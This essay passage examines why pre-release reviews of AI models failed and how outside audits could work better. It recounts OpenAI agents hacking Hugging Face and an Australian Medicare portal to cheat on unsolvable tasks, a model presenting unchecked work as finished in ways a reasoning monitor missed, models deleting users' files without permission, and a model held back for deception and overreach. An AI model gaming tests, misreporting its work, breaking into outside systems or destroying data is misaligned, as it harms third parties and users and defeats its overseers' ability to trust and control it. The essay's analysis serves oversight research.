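On July 4, heavy activity by the agents took down an internal service. Security staff removed some of the agents' access and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the message board. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and by July 8 the agents had a new board. The leaders who handled the outage had not known about the first board, so they treated a problem with the agents' conduct as an ordinary security problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026),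 OpenAI's technical report shows that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

Some warning signs were public. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.6 card that it had seen the model cheat on tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol and would not call any of its own figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. These documents showed that the model cheated, but gave readers little reason to expect that agents would break into another company's computers to do it.

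The cheating was concentrated in tasks the agents could not solve. Before the breach, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 problems had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board, so agents were nearly 50 times as likely to discuss an unsolved problem as a solved one. A review that used only solvable tasks could have missed the cheating.

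OpenAI had included impossible tasks in its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol to see whether a monitor reading only the model's reasoning could tell when the model was not being open about a failure. The monitor missed more of these cases than it had with GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.6 Sol often planned in its reasoning to be transparent and then presented unchecked work as finished. This evaluation did not measure how far an agent would go to pass an impossible test.

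Hugging Face first announced the breach on July 16. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI, as a customer, contacted the company the next day to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and by July 20 it had established that its own agents were responsible. It told the public on July 21.

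### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched for similar incidents and found another. On June 18, an OpenAI agent had entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The agent was working on a health research task at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). It accessed both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

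Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the incident involved four Australian government systems. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing old training and evaluation records. It notified the government on September 10, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. OpenAI has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

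It is unclear which model was responsible for the breach, or whether any published review covered that model. The breach came three weeks before OpenAI published the full GPT-5.6 card, but OpenAI did not discover it until a month afterwards. If the agent ran on a version of GPT-5.6, OpenAI could not have included the breach in the card, even though it was one of the most relevant facts about the model.

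The harm was also much harder to see than in the other cases. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery and their own missing files almost at once, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems. In Australia, the government learned of the breach from OpenAI, which found it only because another failure had prompted a search. There may be similar cases that nobody has looked for.

### The model OpenAI held back

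A review changed OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Gangwar, the model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on September 28 that OpenAI had scrapped the release, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day.

Alignment tests of Astra 6.1 had shown more deception and overreach than in earlier models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) calls this "a potentially dangerous combination". A user can intervene when a model exceeds its instructions and reports this honestly, but may not get the chance if the model also deceives them, especially if it works for long periods without supervision.

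OpenAI had changed how it handled such findings since the GPT-4o update. In May 2025, it wrote that it had used its tests for deception more to track overall progress than to block launches. It promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability stop a release, even if it could not measure them perfectly and even if users liked the model. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, almost 17 months later, is consistent with that promise.

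However, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol in July despite finding that it went beyond users' intentions more than its predecessor did. OpenAI may have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September because that model behaved much worse, or because the company had become stricter after the Hugging Face breach. If the breach was the reason, the same review finding would have led to a release in July and a cancellation in September.

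Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. As with any withheld model, the accuracy of the review's forecast is unknown.

### Sorting the failures by cause

A review can fail to prevent harm for several reasons, and two of these four cases involve more than one.

| Cause | Main cause of | Contributed to |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested the behavior | None | GPT-4o update; probably the Hugging Face breach |
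| Tested but misjudged | None | GPT-4o update; Hugging Face breach |
| Noticed and overruled | GPT-4o update | None |
| Foreseen and accepted | GPT-5.6 Sol deletions | None |
| Arose before or outside the reviewed release | Hugging Face breach; Medicare portal | None |
| Introduced after the original release | None | GPT-4o update |

The GPT-4o update seems best described as "noticed and overruled" because the people who decided to launch it knew about the testers' concerns and went ahead anyway. This classification is open to dispute because OpenAI had no sycophancy test. With one, it could have measured what its testers felt and might have canceled the launch, in which case the missing test would be the main cause.

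The Hugging Face breach does not fit that description, because the leaders who dealt with the July outage had not heard about the message board. OpenAI could have avoided the GPT-4o launch by giving its testers' opinions more weight, but for the breach it needed a rule about whom to tell. It has since introduced clearer rules on when staff must report a concern and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, the person responding must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

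The deletions count as an accepted risk because OpenAI knew the model sometimes destroyed data without permission, and released it with advice to supervise it. Accepting such a risk can be reasonable if the model saves millions of people time and a few of them lose files they could have backed up. But OpenAI made that decision, and the users who lost data may never have opened the system card.

Better tests would directly address only the first two causes in the table, and neither was the main cause of any of these failures. In accounting, by contrast, auditors seem to miss many weaknesses because they never examine the right controls. Four cases are too few to settle the question, and failures with good post-mortems may be unusual, because a developer with no test for a behavior is less likely to notice and write about the harm it causes.

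Much of the testing before these four failures focused on malicious users. OpenAI's blocking tests in 2025 dealt mostly with such users, and for GPT-5.6 the company used more than 700,000 hours of AI chip time to search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request. None of the failures involved a malicious user, but that may be partly because the safeguards against them worked, so the effort was not necessarily wasted.

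These cases cannot give a failure rate, because the comparison includes only releases where something went wrong. To find out how often testers' unease is followed by serious trouble, a researcher would need OpenAI's records of all the updates that testers disliked, including the harmless ones.

### How hindsight changes the warnings

Warnings look clearer once people know what followed. Suppose a security team sees 50 unusual events in three months, each with a 2% chance of leading to a serious breach. On average, one will. Investigators who trace that breach to its start will find an event that the team saw and did not act on, and the failure to act will look like an obvious mistake. At the time, it was one of 50 similar events, and stopping work for each would have meant about 49 needless interruptions.

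Some of the warning signs that OpenAI missed were recognizable without hindsight. Its staff had seen agents reach the internet when they were supposed to have no access, which meant a safeguard had already failed. That was a stronger sign than a tester's feeling that a chatbot was slightly off. OpenAI concluded that it should have responded faster to some early signals, though it acknowledged that it was judging with hindsight.

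OpenAI also estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This probably overstates how well the system would catch the next incident, because OpenAI had used findings from the investigation to make it better at detecting the behavior involved. A fairer test would use a different incident and also count the system's false alarms during ordinary work.

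The breach surprised even specialists. An investigator on METR's report called it "an absolutely wild incident" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The investigator had not seen OpenAI's internal signals from May and June, so this reaction is better evidence of how little outsiders could have predicted from public documents than of what OpenAI's staff should have realized.

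Hindsight affects some cases more than others. OpenAI described the testers' unease about GPT-4o only after the update had failed, when everyone knew what to look for. It published the warning about GPT-5.6 Sol before users complained, so the outcome could not have influenced the wording, though it could still influence which parts of the card people remember. A researcher could reduce that problem by giving the card to readers who do not know what happened, asking them to name the three failures they consider most likely, and counting how many include the deletion of users' files.

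## What makes a review informative?

A review is more informative when the reviewer does not depend on the company and someone checks the reviewer's work. The best evidence for both comes from outside AI, from a randomized trial of pollution auditors in India and a study of inspections at American audit firms. AI developers have begun to make forecasts that can be scored against later behavior. There is much less evidence on how to encourage candor or how much of a company a review should cover.

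### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

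Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. A randomly chosen half of the plants stayed under the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
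- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned more.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took repeat measurements at some plants under the old system.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
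|---|---|---|
| According to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. If we count a reading over the limit as a failure, auditors flagged at most 35% of failures under the old system and at most 86% under the new one. The old system's share is about the same as in Rice and Weber's study of control reports.

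Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants where its pay did not depend on the client. The result is therefore not explained by better auditors choosing to work under the new system.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the drop at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. Truthful reviews of AI systems might change developers' conduct less if no one acts on them.

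The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another. For instance, if a plant can choose its auditor, the auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency, even when engineers repeat some of the readings. A law that only moved auditors' fees into a central fund might therefore achieve much less. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped.

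The main costs were an audit fee nearly twice the usual price and the repeat measurements. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest that insurers, regulators, large customers or an industry levy could pay for AI reviews. They do not recommend any one of these because there is so little evidence about which works best.

AI reviewers would be harder to assign at random than auditors were in Gujarat. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all certified to do the same job. Few organizations evaluate frontier AI, and they specialize, so a group that tests for deception can't simply replace one that tests for help with biological weapons. Repeat measurements would be easier to adopt. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the first team's tests if the developer kept a copy of the version that the first team tested.

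### Who checks the reviewer

PCAOB inspectors check the work of financial auditors, who issue more adverse opinions on internal controls after inspectors criticize their work. A 2015 draft by DeFond and Lennox estimates the size of this effect from 13,933 opinions for the financial years 2010 to 2013. After a mild inspection report, with faults in the control work of about 3% of the inspected audits, the predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0%. After a harsh report, with faults in 39%, it was 5.2%. The comparison controls for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year.

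Auditors probably did not issue more adverse opinions only to satisfy the inspectors. Clients whose accounts later proved wrong were among those that received more adverse opinions. Criticism of other parts of a firm's audits had no detectable effect on its control opinions. Firms that had issued more adverse opinions before an inspection did not get better results from it. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that auditors did more work, although the rise was statistically significant only at the larger firms, which the PCAOB inspects every year. DeFond and Lennox summarize the published version of the study, from 2017, in much the same terms.

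However, the extra adverse opinions were only about as well targeted as the earlier ones. Inspections seem to have made auditors more willing to flag companies, but not clearly better at telling weak companies from sound ones. Auditors also continued to miss most failures. Among clients of the four largest audit firms that later had to restate their accounts, the share with an adverse opinion fell from 19.9% in 2005 to 3.8% in 2010 and recovered only to 9.0% in 2013. These figures are lower than Rice and Weber's partly because they include restatements for which the company never acknowledged a control weakness.

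Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assurance services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB that could set standards, inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. One way to inspect an audit would be to give a second team the same access and check whether it reaches the same conclusion.

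The main objection is that inspectors may reward good paperwork. In interviews that DeFond and Lennox cite, auditors dismissed some of the inspectors' criticism as a difference in professional judgment. In DeFond and Lennox's own sample, inspectors criticized how auditors had tested controls or graded flaws, but never concluded that a particular opinion was wrong. An AI inspectorate could also compare each auditor's conclusions with how the models later behaved.

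An inspectorate could also come under the influence of the companies it oversees. To reduce this risk, Brundage and colleagues propose filling much of its board with people from outside both the AI and auditing industries and letting several governments appoint and remove members.

### Forecasts that can be wrong

No one can score a developer's statement that a risk is "low", and vague commitments cause a similar problem. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's statement that it "may" consult outside experts before a decision. The company complies whether or not it consults them, so the paper recommends naming the conditions that would require a consultation.

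Touzet and colleagues describe a system in which developers estimate how likely and how severe each kind of harm is, independent experts audit the estimates, and regulators compare them with limits set in advance. Those estimates would be specific enough to score. A developer of an invented coding agent might publish this forecast before release:

> From March 1 to May 29, version 1.0 will delete or overwrite users' files without permission in about 4 of every 100,000 sessions (80% range: 2 to 8). There is a 10% chance that a customer will lose more than $100,000 as a result. An outside evaluator will grade one million randomly chosen sessions using the attached instructions and publish the results by June 30. If we replace version 1.0 early, the evaluator will grade the sessions up to the replacement date.

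Suppose the evaluator finds 120 such cases in the million sessions, or 12 per 100,000. That rate is three times the forecast and outside the developer's range. One miss proves little, because even a well-calibrated developer should miss an 80% range one time in five. But if only 10 of 20 independent forecasts fell within their ranges, the developer would almost certainly be overconfident, because a well-calibrated developer would do that badly only about 0.3% of the time.

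Forecasters often score predictions of yes-or-no events with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. The table compares the developer's forecasts with a simple rule that sets each event's probability to how often it followed the developer's last ten releases. All the numbers are invented.

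| Event within 90 days | Developer's forecast | Simple rule | Happened? | Developer's score | Rule's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer loses over $100,000 of data | 10% | 20% | No | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Outsiders publish a universal jailbreak | 70% | 50% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| The agent breaks into an outside system | 5% | 10% | Yes | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| The developer withdraws the model | 5% | 20% | No | 0.00 | 0.04 |
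| Average | | | | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The developer's score of 0.25 beats the simple rule but only matches what someone would get by answering 50% every time. The break-in accounts for 90% of the developer's total, so four forecasts are too few to judge the developer's skill, though they do show which part of the review needs attention.

On average, a developer gets its best Brier score by stating its true belief, but the penalty for slightly misstating that belief is small. If it believes an event has a 10% chance, its expected score is 0.09 if it reports 10% and 0.10 if it reports 0% (lower is better). A company might accept the slightly worse score in exchange for a reassuring system card. A logarithmic score imposes an unlimited penalty for giving a 0% chance to an event that then happens.

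Developers could also choose events that are easy to predict. An outside body could prevent this by setting the same questions for every developer, which would also make their scores comparable. The body would need a rule for changes in method, such as those OpenAI made to its simulation after GPT-5.5.

Scores are least useful for catastrophes. If a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each year, we could learn almost nothing from many years without one about whether the true figure is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. A regulator could instead ask for forecasts of more common warning signs, such as agents escaping from a test environment, though these signs may not predict the disaster itself.

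This is the only one of these reforms that developers have begun to test on AI models, through OpenAI's deployment simulations. It is unclear whether requiring publication of the scores would make the forecasts more accurate.

### What candor costs

A developer that expects a 10% chance of serious data loss may prefer not to publish that estimate, because doing so could increase its risk of being sued. Among companies that restated their financial results, those that had warned of weak controls were sued more often.

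Homewood and colleagues explain that employees may also hide problems from a reviewer because they fear retaliation, doubt that anything will change, or stand to gain financially from a launch. They cite research from other fields in which employees told outside reviewers about problems they had not reported to senior managers, but also a study in which people were more willing to be dishonest as a group when the group shared the rewards. They recommend private interviews, anonymous reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and clear guidance on what confidentiality agreements allow employees to tell a reviewer.

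Reviewers also need protection. A developer whose share price fell after a critical report could sue a small evaluator, and that risk might deter the evaluator from examining the most dangerous systems. Brundage and colleagues favor a safe harbor, which would legally protect auditors and researchers who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. Developers could offer much of this protection now by promising not to sue these testers or suspend their accounts.

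Protecting developers themselves is more controversial. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in exchange for a shallow audit would be worse than no shield for almost everyone. A narrower law could limit how a developer's warnings are used against it in court without shielding it from lawsuits over its conduct. If a developer warned in March that its agent sometimes deleted files, a customer who lost data in May could still sue, but could not use the warning as evidence that the developer knew about the flaw.

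Legal protection for developers that disclose flaws raises a difficulty, because knowing about a harm often makes causing it worse. A developer that releases a product knowing that it destroys data seems more to blame than one that had no idea. Suppose developers now disclose 30 of every 100 serious flaws and fix all 30, while the other 70 stay hidden and unfixed. If legal protection raises disclosures to 60 but makes developers less eager to fix what they disclose, more flaws will get fixed only if developers fix more than 30 of the 60. A law could make this more likely by ending the protection if the developer has not fixed the flaw or restricted the product within, for example, 60 days.

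It is unclear whether this kind of protection would lead AI developers to disclose more. The evidence that candor harms those who disclose comes from accounting, and it does not show how well any particular remedy works.

### What the review covers

A reviewer can be right about one model and wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- The reviewer examines the main product while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company.
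- The developer changes the model's tools, filters or instructions after the review.
- Parts that are safe on their own become dangerous in combination.
- The product is secure, but a thief can steal the model's weights and run it without safeguards.

The Hugging Face breach is an example of the first problem, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. A review of everything OpenAI was running might have included that model, though reviewers would still have had to recognize the danger.

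Some statistical evidence supports reviewing the whole organization, since company-wide control weaknesses were the ones linked to later accounting fraud. For an AI developer, a company-wide review might examine who can overrule the safety staff, which systems internal agents can reach and how the company uses its computing power. An unexplained gap in the computing records could reveal a training run that the reviewers didn't know about.

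Because a system can change after it is reviewed, Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the model version, settings and product it covers, and to expire after a material change. Reviewers would examine slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, and would do an extra review after a new release or serious incident. Software would monitor settings that change too often for people to check.

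There is no agreement on how large a change must be to count as material. Requiring a fresh review for every new filter might lead developers to delay useful repairs. But if only a new model required one, a review of Astra would have stayed in force when OpenAI launched its always-on agents on the same model.

Reviews could also begin before a developer's own staff use a model widely, or before a large test gives agents access to powerful tools. This would require reviewers to work inside the company during development, when its information is most sensitive. A wider review would also leave the same reviewers less time for each system, so they might miss a flaw that they would have found in a narrower review. The evidence from AI consists of a few well-documented failures, which show what launch reviews can leave out but not how many failures a wider review would have predicted.

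### Proposals for outside audits

Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) covers other proposals from state and federal legislators, the executive branch and industry. Voluntary audits may start sooner. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI labs have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

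Homewood and colleagues propose that an outsider check whether a developer follows its own framework. Such a check could reveal that the developer ignored its policies, but not that the policies were ineffective. In the simplest version, an accounting firm compares the framework with documents such as organization charts, and the public learns that a review took place but not what it found. In the fullest version, accountants and technical specialists examine the company's systems every 12 months and publish a summary, and the company delays certain releases or development work until it complies in key areas.

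Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | What the auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | One system, for weeks or a few months | Well-hidden abilities; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Key systems, internal records and staff, for months | Problems outside the sample; deliberate concealment | $1 million or more |
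| 3: high | All models and safety decisions, for years | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Everything, continuously, with surprise inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of that year, but levels 3 and 4 might take until 2027 even with heavy investment. Their cost estimates are very uncertain. Still, $1 million is only 0.2% of the annual revenue that brings a developer under New York's law, so the fee alone is not a strong objection to level 2.

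Auditors could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high level does not mean that the company is safe. The levels measure access and effort, not accuracy. Researchers don't yet know whether level 2 audits predict failures better than level 1 audits, but they could study this if auditors published the level of each audit along with specific forecasts.

### Access, expertise and capture

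Developers worry that auditors will leak secrets or make them easier to steal. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Developers can reduce this risk by having auditors work on site and logging every file the auditors open. Developers can also use security as an excuse to withhold embarrassing information. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already can.

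Few organizations have all the necessary skills. Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of reviewer, including these three:

| Reviewer | Knowledge of AI | Experience of compliance reviews | Ability to protect secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluation organizations | High | Low | Medium |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |

These are the researchers' judgments from 2025, not measurements of how well each group performs. A joint team could cover the gaps, but its members might each assume that someone else was responsible for a problem. Brundage and colleagues would make one lead auditor answer for the whole report. They estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI at specialized organizations, so a sudden legal requirement could produce many hurried audits. The methods are also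 struggling to keep up with the models, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

The objection most directly related to the Gujarat trial is capture, in which reviewers come to serve the companies they review. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies. It calls for evaluators that are not owned by developers, do no other significant business with them and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The signatories also want each developer to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements.

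These conditions would remove the most obvious conflicts of interest. But Brundage and colleagues point out that an evaluator may still soften its findings to win the next contract or keep its access to future models. In Gujarat, the researchers addressed this by not letting plants choose their auditors. A weak auditing system could even be harmful if a developer used a favorable audit to deflect criticism. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessments could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

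Some direct evidence from AI comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which analyzes public information on how companies have responded to outside evaluations. A company's response can show that an evaluation influenced it, but not that the evaluation was accurate. The new voluntary audits could help establish accuracy if developers let another team repeat a random sample of the auditors' tests and publish how often the results agree.
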